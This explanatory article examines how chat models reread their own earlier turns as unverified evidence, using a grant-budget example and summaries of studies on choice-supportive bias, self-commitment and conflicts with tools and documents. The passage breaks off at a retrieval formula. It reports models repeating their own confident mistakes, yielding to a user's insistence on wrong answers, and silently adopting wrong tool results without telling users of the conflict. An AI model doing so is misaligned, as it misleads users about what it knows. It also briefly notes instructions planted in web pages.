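# Conversation history as unverified evidence in long AI dialogues

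## How a chat model rereads its own earlier turns

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes replies to a person's messages. It is built on a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A conversation can run to hundreds of messages, and the model makes many statements along the way. It takes some from documents or search results, recalls some from training, infers some from what it wrote earlier, and repeats some from the user. When it writes its next reply, all of these statements are in one transcript, which rarely includes a record of which ones anyone checked. This matters most in long projects, where a figure the model guessed in its third message can end up in a budget in its sixtieth.

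### What the model reads at each turn

The model keeps no memory of a chat between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers whose software calls Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the software must send the full history with every request. OpenAI likewise describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". When a user types a twentieth message, the chat application sends it with the previous nineteen, the model's nineteen replies and any standing instructions. The model reads all of this and writes a reply, which the application adds to the transcript for the next request. Each response, as Anthropic's *Context windows* puts it, "becomes part of a future input".

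A model's context is all the text it reads when it produces its next reply. An earlier turn is a message that the model produced earlier in the same conversation and that is now part of its context. Every model has a context window, which is the limit on how much context it can take. For Claude Fable 5, the limit is 1,000,000 tokens, or several novels' worth of text.

Anthropic compares the context window to working memory, in contrast to the much larger body of text that the model learned from in training. A model can state a fact because it is in the context or because training left it in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Recalling a fact "from memory" means drawing it from the parameters. Once the model writes that fact down, it is also in the context from the next turn on, in the same kind of text as everything else the model has written, and the distinction is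 lost.

Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so that the application sends only the new message. The model still receives the earlier messages, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a stored chain as input.

When a model can use tools, such as a web search or a command line, it may reread the conversation several times while responding to a single user message. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) works through a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (an agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions it requests). The user asks for a fix to an error in a file. The model asks to read the file, and the agent adds the contents to the context and calls the model again. The model then writes that it can see the issue on line 42 and requests an edit. By the third call, the context also contains the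 confirmation of the edit and the model's own remark about line 42. The model rereads that diagnosis before any test has confirmed it, and asks to run the tests.

Developers do not have to send a model's earlier replies back to it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) call doing so a largely unexamined design choice and describe a real conversation in which it led to a bug. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a technique for mapping complex data, and three turns later asked for a different technique, t-SNE, instead. With its earlier reply in the context, the model carried a setting over from the old code into the new code, where it caused the bug. The model wrote correct code when that reply was removed. One example does not show how often this happens.

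### What a role marker records

The model receives the messages as one continuous text, with markers that show where each begins and what role it has. Most companies don't show this raw text to users, but OpenAI (2025) published the format for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run. Each message consists of an opening marker, a header, the content, and a closing marker. The header gives one of five roles. System messages contain settings such as the current date, and developer messages contain the instructions of whoever built the product. User messages are typically what the person typed, assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages contain what a tool returned, with the tool's name in place of the role. A header can also show whether an assistant message is reasoning or a final answer, which tool it is addressed to, and what type of data it contains.

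The chat format has no field to record whether anyone checked the content. The assistant marker is the same whether the model has just read a figure in an official document or made it up.

The role marker is weak evidence even of who wrote a message. In Anthropic's interface, earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and a developer can write them by hand, as in Anthropic's own example. Another company's model can also write a turn in the conversation. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that tool results are also sent in messages with the user role, where a separate tag identifies them.

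OpenAI ranks five roles by whose instructions prevail in a conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, then tool. This ranking does not measure reliability. A web page belongs at the bottom because a stranger may have planted an instruction in it, but it may still be a much better source for a fact than the model's recollection, which ranks one place higher. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* similarly tells developers that if the user would not expect Claude to trust a file, they should send it only as a tool result. This protects the user from hostile instructions but does not ensure that the figures in the file are right.

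The role markers give only a rough record of where text came from, because each one labels a whole message. They help somewhat while a search result is still in its own tool message. Once the model repeats the result in a reply, the repeated text is labeled as the assistant's, perhaps in the same sentence as a guess.

### What does not come back

The transcript the model rereads also often lacks the parts that would show how the model arrived at a statement.

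Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user sees a summary of it or nothing at all. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to drop this reasoning once the model has given its final answer. In its worked example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is, and the model reasons that this is simple arithmetic and answers 4. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the software sends back the first question and its answer without the reasoning. Reasoning that leads to a tool call is an exception. The software sends it back with the tool's result so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the period of GPT-5.5, describes the same general practice of keeping the questions and answers and dropping the reasoning.

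By default, older Claude models keep only the current turn's reasoning in context. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and the Fable and Mythos families also keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. OpenAI's *Model guidance* reports the same change with GPT-5.6. It recommends keeping all the reasoning when a task's goals and assumptions stay stable, and only the current turn's when the earlier reasoning is no longer relevant.

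Even with these models, the earlier reasoning may be unavailable, because a Claude model can read the stored reasoning of only some other Claude models. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, Opus receives the earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. This switch can happen automatically, such as when one model refuses a request and the system passes it to another.

Software can also remove old tool results. An optional feature described in Anthropic's *Context editing* clears the oldest ones when the context passes a set size, and leaves a placeholder noting the removal. OpenCode, another coding agent, can prune old tool outputs as well. When a conversation outgrows the context window, software often uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter version. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that the agent may keep the full transcript in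 storage, but the model no longer receives whatever the shorter version leaves out.

### A grant application

Suppose a user wants help with a grant application on behalf of three partner organisations. The user mentions that the deadline is 14 March. The model writes from memory that the funder pays at most 60,000 euros per project. It then uses a tool to look up the formatting rules, finds a ten-page limit, and tells the user. When the user asks for a budget, the model divides the cap by three and allocates 20,000 euros to each partner. Later, it opens the funder's web page for this year's call, which lists a cap of 45,000 euros.

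Each of these statements is a claim, a single statement in the context that can be true or false. A claim's provenance is where it came from, which can be the user, a document, a tool, or the model's own memory or inference. Its verification status is whether anyone has checked it against a source outside the model, and with what result.

| Claim | Provenance | Verification status | What rests on it |
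|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline is 14 March | The user | Unchecked | The work schedule |
| The cap is 60,000 euros | The model's memory | Unchecked at first; the funder's page later contradicts it | The partners' shares |
| The limit is ten pages | A tool, then repeated by the model | Checked: it matches the lookup | The length of each part of the application |
| Each partner gets 20,000 euros | The model's inference | Unchecked; it fails along with the 60,000 cap | Whatever each partner plans to spend |
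| The cap is 45,000 euros | A document, the funder's page | Taken directly from an outside source | Corrected shares of 15,000 euros |

The deadline is an example of a claim that is unchecked without being doubtful. The user may have the funder's announcement open and is probably a better source than the model's memory. But nobody in the conversation has checked the date, and if the user copied it from last year's form, the application could arrive too late.

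The error in the 20,000 euros is harder to spot because the division is correct. But the result depends on the cap, on there being three partners, and on equal shares, which the model assumed. When the funder's page shows that the cap is 45,000, the three shares together exceed it by 15,000. Nothing in the transcript links the shares to the cap, so unless somebody notices the connection, a reply may correct the cap and leave the old shares unchanged.

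A checked claim still depends on its source. If the web page had been for last year's call, it would have been no reason to give up the 60,000.

Thirty messages later, it is harder to tell which figure has evidence behind it, because the page limit and the 60,000 cap both appear in the model's earlier turns, in the same plain wording and under the same marker. Someone could trace the ten-page limit back to the tool's output as long as that output is still in the context. If the software has cleared it, the claim remains without its evidence. Doubts can also be lost. The model's reasoning may have noted that 60,000 was only a vague recollection, while its reply gave the figure without a hedge. If the model drops old reasoning, the figure stays in the context without that warning.

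Now the user asks how much each partner can spend. The context contains the model's earlier figure of 20,000 and the funder's page, which gives a cap that implies 15,000. The answer depends on how much weight the model gives its earlier turns, and in particular on whether it trusts a figure more because it appears under the model's own marker. A separate question is whether the model can tell the status of its claims, for example whether it could report, if asked, that it gave the cap from memory but looked up the page limit.

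A model could do well on one of these and badly on the other. It might correctly report that it never checked the 60,000 but keep budgeting with it. Or it might switch to 45,000 only because that figure is more recent, and switch just as readily to a wrong one. Some remedies do not rely on the model's judgement of its own statements. A developer can remove the earlier turns, or have a source consulted again before the model reuses a figure. Software can also keep a claim record, an entry beside the conversation that lists a claim's provenance, evidence, status and dependencies. When the cap changes, the software can then flag the three shares that depend on it for correction.

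## Whether an earlier answer is evidence for itself

In the grant example, the model tells the user that the cap is 60,000 euros. This is some evidence for the user, who doesn't have the model's information, because a model's recollection of such a figure is usually better than a guess. The model is in a different position when it rereads the figure ten messages later, because the figure came from its own information.

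There is a simple argument that rereading its own answer should not make a model more confident in it. The model produced the answer from the same information it has now, and its confidence should already reflect how strongly that information supports the answer.

An observation supports option A over option B only if it is more likely when A is true than when B is true. Suppose a model gets 70% of two-option questions right. To someone without the model's information, the answer A is 7/3 times as likely if A is true as if B is true. But the model's answer depends only on its information and perhaps on chance. For a reader who already has all that information, the model was equally likely to write A whichever option is true, so its answer supports neither.

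### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the model is 70% sure of A, and an independent adviser, who is right 70% of the time, says B. The adviser's evidence is as strong as the model's and points the other way, so the model should end at 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(A, given that the adviser says B) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

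The numerator is the chance that the adviser says B when A is true (0.3) times the model's confidence in A (0.7). The denominator is that product plus the chance that the adviser says B when B is true times the model's confidence in B.

The error is easier to see in odds. A confidence of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, and a witness who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds by 7/3 in favour of their answer. If the model counts its own earlier answer as a second witness for A, its odds rise to 49 to 9, or 84%, before the adviser answers. The adviser's disagreement then lowers the model's confidence in A only to 70%, when it should be 50%.

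Repetition makes this worse. If a model is 70% confident in an answer, finds that answer in three of its earlier turns, and counts each as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 97% even though it has learned nothing new.

### When an earlier answer does carry information

The argument only works if the model still has the information it had before, and in a long conversation it often doesn't. Software may have dropped the reasoning behind an answer or cleared the tool result it came from. Suppose a model is 55% sure of A at a glance, but earlier it reached A through a long calculation of a kind it gets right 90% of the time. The answer is now the only trace of that calculation, so the model should be about 90% sure of A.

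But a guess leaves the same kind of trace as a lookup, as the ten-page limit and the 60,000 cap did in the grant example. Suppose that half of such statements come from lookups and are right 95% of the time, and half are guesses and are right 60% of the time. A model that can't tell which is which should be about 78% sure of each one. That is too low for the page limit, which was looked up, and too high for the cap, which was a guess. A record of where each claim came from would let the model judge how far to trust it.

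An earlier answer also depends partly on chance, because a model usually picks its words at random, in proportion to the probability it gives each one. If it gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, about three in ten conversations will contain B. A model that then treats B as its best answer will defend the one to which it gave the lower probability.

If a model does a hard calculation twice and gets the same result, the agreement is some evidence that the result is right, because many chance errors would not happen twice. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose each attempt at a two-option question is right 70% of the time, and the second attempt repeats the first half the time. Two matching answers then justify about 75% confidence, compared with 84% if the attempts were independent. Even this smaller gain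 requires the model to work out the second answer without relying on the first.

The user's silence may also be evidence that an answer is right. Suppose the user would notice and correct one wrong figure in five, and would never object to a right one. If they read the answer and say nothing, confidence in the figure should rise from 70% to about 74%. But if the user asked because they had no idea what the cap was, their silence is not evidence, because they would not notice an error.

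### Reasons to stay consistent

A model can have good reason to keep to an earlier answer whether or not it is true. If it called the partners "Partner 1" to "Partner 3" in the first draft of the budget, it should use the same names in the second. No evidence favours these names, but changing them would make work for the user. Changing a factual claim makes work too. If the user has already sent the partners their figures, it is a nuisance for the model to switch back and forth with every small shift in probability.

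These drawbacks are a reason to explain a change, or to wait for better evidence before making one, but they shouldn't make the model more confident. If the model is 50% confident in the 60,000 figure after the adviser's comment, it could leave the figure in the draft for now, but it should tell the user that the figure is as likely to be wrong as right and that checking the funder's page would settle it.

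### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec centers on a chain of command, which the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Like the ranking of roles in OpenAI's message format, the chain of command applies to instructions and doesn't help determine whether a claim is true.

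The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a subsection called "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, lists several of its principles. A model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the context is out of date or that the model has misread it. It should also distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred. In the grant example, this would separate the deadline, which the user gave, from the 20,000-euro shares, which the model inferred.

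None of the principles that KIberblick lists covers how far a model should trust its own factual claims. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the subsection explains how context should inform a model's understanding of people's "intentions and preferences". OpenAI's general value of honesty is more relevant, because it includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. A model that reports 84% confidence when its evidence supports only 70% falls short of that value. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage that KIberblick quotes, that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

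Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the constitution as a detailed description of the company's vision for Claude's values and behaviour, with the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character would leave a question as narrow as whether an earlier answer is evidence for itself mostly to the model's judgement.

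### Hiding a model's answer from it

An experimenter can test that judgement by editing the transcript to show or hide a chat model's earlier answer, then comparing the results. This is impossible with people, who can't be made to forget an answer they have just given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with multiple-choice questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*.

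Their main test asked for the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model answered "a" or "b". A second prompt repeated the question, with the model's answer either shown or replaced by "xx", and invited the model to change its answer. This prompt also described an adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, which agreed, disagreed, or had its answer replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answers and accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

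The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the scores it gave to "a" and "b" before choosing, rather than by asking it how sure it was. They adjusted the scale so that confidence roughly matched how often the model was right.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its earlier answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the earlier answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Gemma never changed its answer when its own was visible and the adviser's was hidden.

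Fewer changes of mind are not necessarily a fault. Some of the changes with the answer hidden happened only because the model drew a new answer at random, and a visible answer can prevent these. Gemma's confidence is stronger evidence of a mistake. When neither answer was visible, its confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. When its own answer was visible and the adviser's was hidden, it was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had no new information. This is choice-supportive bias, greater confidence in an answer merely because it is shown as the model's own.

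The effect is larger than the double counting in the worked example. Counting an answer as a second witness, with reliability equal to the original confidence, raises a confidence of 70% by 14 points and raises no starting confidence by more than 15 points.

### An overreaction in the other direction

Gemma also made the opposite mistake of giving too much weight to an adviser who disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues compared its changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner applying Bayes' rule. With its own answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.095 times as much when the adviser agreed. In the worked example, a change 2.58 times as large as it should be would lower the model's confidence from 70% to about 18% instead of 50%.

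On a two-option question, an ideal reasoner keeps its answer whenever it is more confident than the adviser is accurate. Gemma needed to be far surer than that:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma kept its answer more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When Gemma was less than 77% sure of its answer, it switched more often than not after an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Models yield similarly when users object, although here the objection came from another model.

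These figures are for the hidden answer. When Gemma could see its answer, it still overreacted to disagreement, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. But the boost partly offset the overreaction. Under disagreement, Gemma was underconfident by 0.30 with its answer hidden and overconfident by only 0.09 with it visible. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, the two errors cancelled almost completely. Hiding a model's earlier answers could therefore make it worse at handling disagreement, unless something else corrects the overreaction.

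Three more models showed the same bias, though not to the same degree. The table gives the share of answers they changed when the adviser disagreed, and how much their confidence rose when they could see their own answer:

| Model | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer visible | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.18 |
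| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

GPT-4o changed its answer in only 0.7% of cases when its earlier answer was visible and the adviser's was hidden, compared with 35.2% when both were hidden. But when the adviser disagreed, showing the model its earlier answer did little to help it keep that answer. The same model can therefore appear to change its answers rarely or easily, depending on whether it is contradicted.

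All of these models are well behind those of late 2026. The pattern extends beyond geography. The researchers fitted a statistical model of Gemma's behaviour to four-option general-knowledge questions, and it also predicted Gemma's choices and confidence on school mathematics problems. However, all of the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers did not test the longer, free-form answers that most conversations contain.

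### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

A model might keep its earlier answer by copying it without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, which it always answered correctly, and in some cases replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer in 74.5% of those cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was rereading the question. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although that average includes cases in which the adviser backed the wrong answer.

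Another explanation is that models give more weight to text in the context than to facts learned in training. To test this, the researchers put 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the evidence was in the context along with the earlier answer. The bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 17.2% when it was visible.

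Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model uses its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. That would be reasonable if the evidence were gone, but in this experiment the list of cities was still in the prompt. Some of o1-preview's reluctance to switch may have been justified, because that model reasons before it answers and the second prompt included its answer but not its reasoning.

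In the last of these tests, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that Gemma sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own. However, they also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give its answer less weight. A cleaner test would have changed only the stated source.

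If the conclusion is right, Gemma should have given more weight to another model's answer than to its own. Another model may draw on different information or make different mistakes, so its answer can be evidence. Gemma's own answer added nothing to what it already had, yet only that answer made it more confident.

People show a similar bias. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the general direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their first judgement strongly biased the estimate. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind and makes it easier to plan around actions that can't be undone. A chat model has less need for this shortcut because it rereads the whole conversation at every turn.

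### How one answer affects another question

An earlier answer can also influence the model's answer to a different, related question, an effect called self-commitment. In the grant example, after answering that the funder pays for travel, a model might become more likely to answer that the funder also pays for equipment, without any evidence about equipment.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured self-commitment in 22 open-weight models. The study covered 120 subjects, including foods, animals, activities and professions, with six yes-or-no questions about each. For chess, these included whether it is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Pairing the questions about each subject in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. For each pair, Armstrong made two versions of a conversation, one with "Yes" and one with "No" written into the model's own turn as the answer to the first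 question, and then asked the second. The two versions differed in a single token.

The measure of the effect is the coupling:

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two questions, a₁ is the answer to q₁, and ℓ is the log-odds of answering Yes to q₂, or log P(Yes) − log P(No). If the chance of a second Yes is 60% after a first Yes and 40% after a first No, the coupling is about 0.8. A coupling of zero means the first answer made no difference to the second, and a negative coupling means a first Yes made a second Yes less likely.

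The first answer shifted the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest. Armstrong had chosen the answers, so they could not contain information about chess. But in the main version of the test, the model had to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, so the first answer was a clue to which adult it was playing. Someone who thinks most politicians are honest probably also thinks they are trustworthy. Some influence from the first answer is therefore reasonable in a survey, and the size of the shift alone doesn't show how far the models went wrong.

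Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers that represents what it has processed so far. The difference between the lists after "Yes" and after "No" is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The more similar the directions for two questions were, the higher their coupling tended to be. Within each model, one shared direction accounted for most of the coupling. Removing it left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random direction left nearly all of it in most models.

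This direction may not be specific to commitment, because removing it also changed how some models answered questions asked on their own. Even with the gentlest removal method, Qwen3-1.7B kept its original answer on only 60% of such questions. The figure was at least 90% for 16 of the 19 models that had gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no, and advises against removing it in practice without testing the effect on the task.

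In 15 of the 19 tuned models, a first Yes made a second Yes less likely in more than half of the pairs. This can be consistent, since a model that has called a tomato a fruit has reason to deny that it is a vegetable. But tuning itself reversed the effect for some questions. Armstrong pushed each model's internal state a fixed distance towards "Yes" along the shared direction, and measured the share of questions for which this made a Yes less likely. Tuning raised this share from 0% to 14%, from 0% to 49%, and from 21% to 43% in the three raw models that had a tuned counterpart. In a later release of one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it was 96%.

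Changing the system prompt reversed the effect for that release. With the same questions and inserted answers, only 12% of pairs had a positive coupling when the prompt asked the model to answer as a survey respondent, compared with 81% when it asked the model to be a helpful assistant. Some difference between the two roles would make sense, but it is hard to see how, in most pairs, a first answer could be evidence for the second under one prompt and against it under the other.

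The models in this study had at most 73 billion parameters and answered in one word, without reasoning first. A first answer may influence a model differently if the model wrote it out itself, with an explanation. Still, a developer can't assume that an earlier answer will push later ones towards agreement, or that a result from one model or prompt will hold for another.

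## Earlier answers against documents, tools and search results

In most of the tests described so far, the only challenge to a model's earlier answer was another model's opinion. In the grant example, the model has told the user that the cap is 60,000 euros, but the funder's page, which is much better evidence, gives it as 45,000.

How hard it is for the page to override the 60,000 figure depends on where the figure is. If the model has never mentioned it, the figure exists only in the model's parameters. If the model wrote background notes for itself on the funder, the figure is in the context as part of a passage. If the model has told the user the figure, it is in the context as an answer. Tools and documents usually override what a model merely remembers, often even when they are wrong, but they override text that a model wrote less reliably.

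### What the model remembers but has not said

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) wrote a test of 542 factual questions with verified answers. They asked each model for its best guess without tools. In a separate pass, they asked again and supplied a tool result they had made either correct or incorrect. The model's first answer was not in the context, so the tool result could conflict only with knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

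The four instruction-tuned models tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, followed a correct tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. But when their own answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they usually repeated the tool's error. In a single test, a 70-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, keeping 21% of its correct answers.

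The models also did not mention the conflict in any of the 120 replies to incorrect tool results that two annotators read. A user would not learn from these replies that the model had started with a different answer.

The format accounted for part of this deference. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of as a tool result, Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 35 points less often and Llama 3.1 8B 11 points less often. The rates for the other three models did not change.

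More capable models may defer more to tools. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models a tool that classifies items in a network by their links to other items. Among the models that could use the tool, agreement with its output rose from 60% to 98% as capability increased. On one part of the data, the largest model followed this tool, which was right 71% of the time, although a different tool was right 81% of the time.

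Whether deference is a mistake depends on which source is usually right. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, had seven models answer mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions twice, once from memory alone and once with tools alone. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. These included 7.2% where the tool-based answer was right, 2.7% where the remembered answer was right, and 4.2% where both were wrong. For a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for tool use, the answers conflicted on 83.2% of questions, including 38.1% where the remembered answer was right and 1.2% where the tool-based answer was. A model can choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong inputs, so a result is not reliable just because it came from outside the model.

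### Background text the model wrote

Some systems have a model write a short background passage about a question, then answer using both that passage and a retrieved one. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, studied what happens when the two passages disagree. They selected questions that the model answered correctly from one passage alone and incorrectly from the other alone, then showed it both.

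GPT-4 answered 17.7% of the questions in one dataset correctly when only the passage from Wikipedia was right, although it had answered every question correctly when given that passage alone. It scored 91.3% when only the generated passage was right. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also favored the generated passages.

A model might favor a generated passage over a Wikipedia passage because the generated one matches the answer the model would give without either. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions where the model's unaided answer differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still took its answer from the generated passage 67.8% of the time and from the Wikipedia passage 12.9% of the time. It gave its unaided answer less than 1% of the time.

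Authorship explains only part of the preference. Models also favoured passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly than their own. Generated passages shared more words with the question than retrieved ones did, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. Generated passages were also complete, while the retrieval system cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words. When the researchers cut off the generated passages in the same way, Llama 2 13B's preference for them fell from 0.61 to 0.22, on a scale from −1 (always following the retrieved passage) to 1 (always following the generated one).

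These models date from 2023, but a model's earlier reply would have the same advantages of form in any chat. The reply is complete and addresses the user's question in the user's own terms, while the funder's page may give the cap in a subordinate clause under "eligible costs".

### An answer already given in the conversation

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put models' own mistakes back into a conversation and varied the evidence against those mistakes. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which documents contain the answer to each question. One question asks who wrote a 2022 university article, which is identified mainly by a description of a researcher quoted in it.

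Four open-weight models answered the questions without any documents. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers replayed it to the same model in one of three forms, where *c* is the wrong answer:

- a hedged guess in the model's own turn: "My best guess is *c*, but I'm not sure."
- a confident answer in the model's own turn: "The answer is *c*."
- a user's insistence: "I'm certain the answer is *c*. Please confirm it."

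In a control condition, they left the wrong answer out. They combined these conditions with four levels of evidence: no passages, neutral passages that mentioned neither answer, partial evidence from relevant documents that lacked the correct answer, and complete evidence that included it. For each question and level of evidence, a model read the same passages in the same order in every condition, so the passages could not explain any difference between conditions. The experiment covered 709 questions and 26,665 conditions. The models had no search tools.

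The table shows how often a model that gave an answer repeated its confident wrong one:

| Evidence | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Neutral | 65.9% | 90.1% | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| Partial | 37.1% | 75.8% | 43.7% | 41.0% |
| Complete | 2.1% | 27.6% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

When the passages contained the correct answer, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss repeated their earlier mistake in only 0.6% to 3.0% of all replies, and their accuracy stayed within about two points of what it was without the earlier answer. Nemotron repeated its mistake in 27.5% of replies, and its accuracy fell by 16.1 points, from about 73% to 57%.

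Nemotron may partly have had trouble reading the passages, since it was also the least accurate of the four when no earlier answer was present. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on 82 of the 383 questions it answered correctly from the passages when its mistake was absent, it went back to the mistake when its confident mistake was in the context.

The wording of the earlier answer made a large difference. Nemotron repeated a hedged guess in only 7.5% of replies, so a figure may be harder to correct later if the model first states it without hedging.

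The clarity of the evidence probably matters too. "Complete" evidence contained the correct answer somewhere in up to 3,000 words, but not necessarily every step needed to recognise it as the answer. In a smaller study, Pagadala and colleagues used excerpts that a model had checked to make sure they settled the question. Five models, including Nemotron, gave 180 replies to nine questions. Half of the replies were given with a hedged wrong answer in the context, and none of them repeated it.

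### Without adequate evidence

The earlier answer explains only part of the high rates in the upper rows of the table. A model asked the same question again with no new information may well give the same answer from its parameters. A better baseline is how the model answers when it has the same passages but not the earlier answer.

Gemma provides the clearest case. With neutral passages and no earlier answer in the context, it declined to answer 383 questions, which was reasonable because the passages didn't contain the answers. When the researchers added its earlier confident wrong answer to each question, which provided no new evidence, Gemma still declined 190 of them but repeated the wrong answer on 160.

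Models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. Across all the wordings, Gemma declined in 57.8% of its replies with neutral passages, and Nemotron in 0.6%. A model that always answers has more chances to repeat an earlier answer.

Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers may not help. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered questions about a video as new clues arrived over seven turns. Its accuracy was 54.7% with the instruction and 58.0% without it.

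### What the insisting user does and does not show

The user's insistence was more harmful than the model's own confident answer. With complete evidence, the insistence reduced Nemotron's accuracy by 32.9 points and gpt-oss's by 12.6. Nemotron adopted the wrong answer in about half of its replies and gpt-oss in only 4.7%, but the share of questions gpt-oss declined rose from 0.4% to 8.3%.

The experiment can't establish that a claim carries more weight when it comes from the user, because the insisting condition changed both the speaker and the wording and added a request for confirmation. A model may respond that it can't confirm the claim, which counts here as declining to answer.

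In other runs, Pagadala and colleagues let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search, and tested the effect of the speaker separately from the wording by putting the same hedged sentence in either the user's turn or the model's. When the sentence was in the user's turn, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 7 percentage points more often and Nemotron 7 points less often, so the average difference across the two models was zero.

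None of these conditions attributed the mistake to another model, so they don't show whether a model keeps an answer because it gave that answer itself. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ownership differently, by giving ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, a record of fruitless searches and measuring whether they then tried a more productive approach.

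Eight of the nine models in the main comparison changed approach less often after ten fruitless searches than after ten neutral ones of the same length. Qwen3-Next's rate fell from 87% to 23.5%, and Opus 5's from 100% to 85%. Describing the searches as a previous assistant's work rather than the model's own made no detectable difference. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found that Gemma 3 12B favoured an answer only when it was presented as the model's own. Presenting work as the model's own may matter for an answer but not for a line of investigation, or it may matter only for some models.

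### Finding, reading and using a source

In these experiments with supplied passages, the researchers did the searching. A model that has to find its own evidence can also fail to correct a mistake because it never sees the right text. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) separates the two problems with a simple formula:

P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used, given retrieved)

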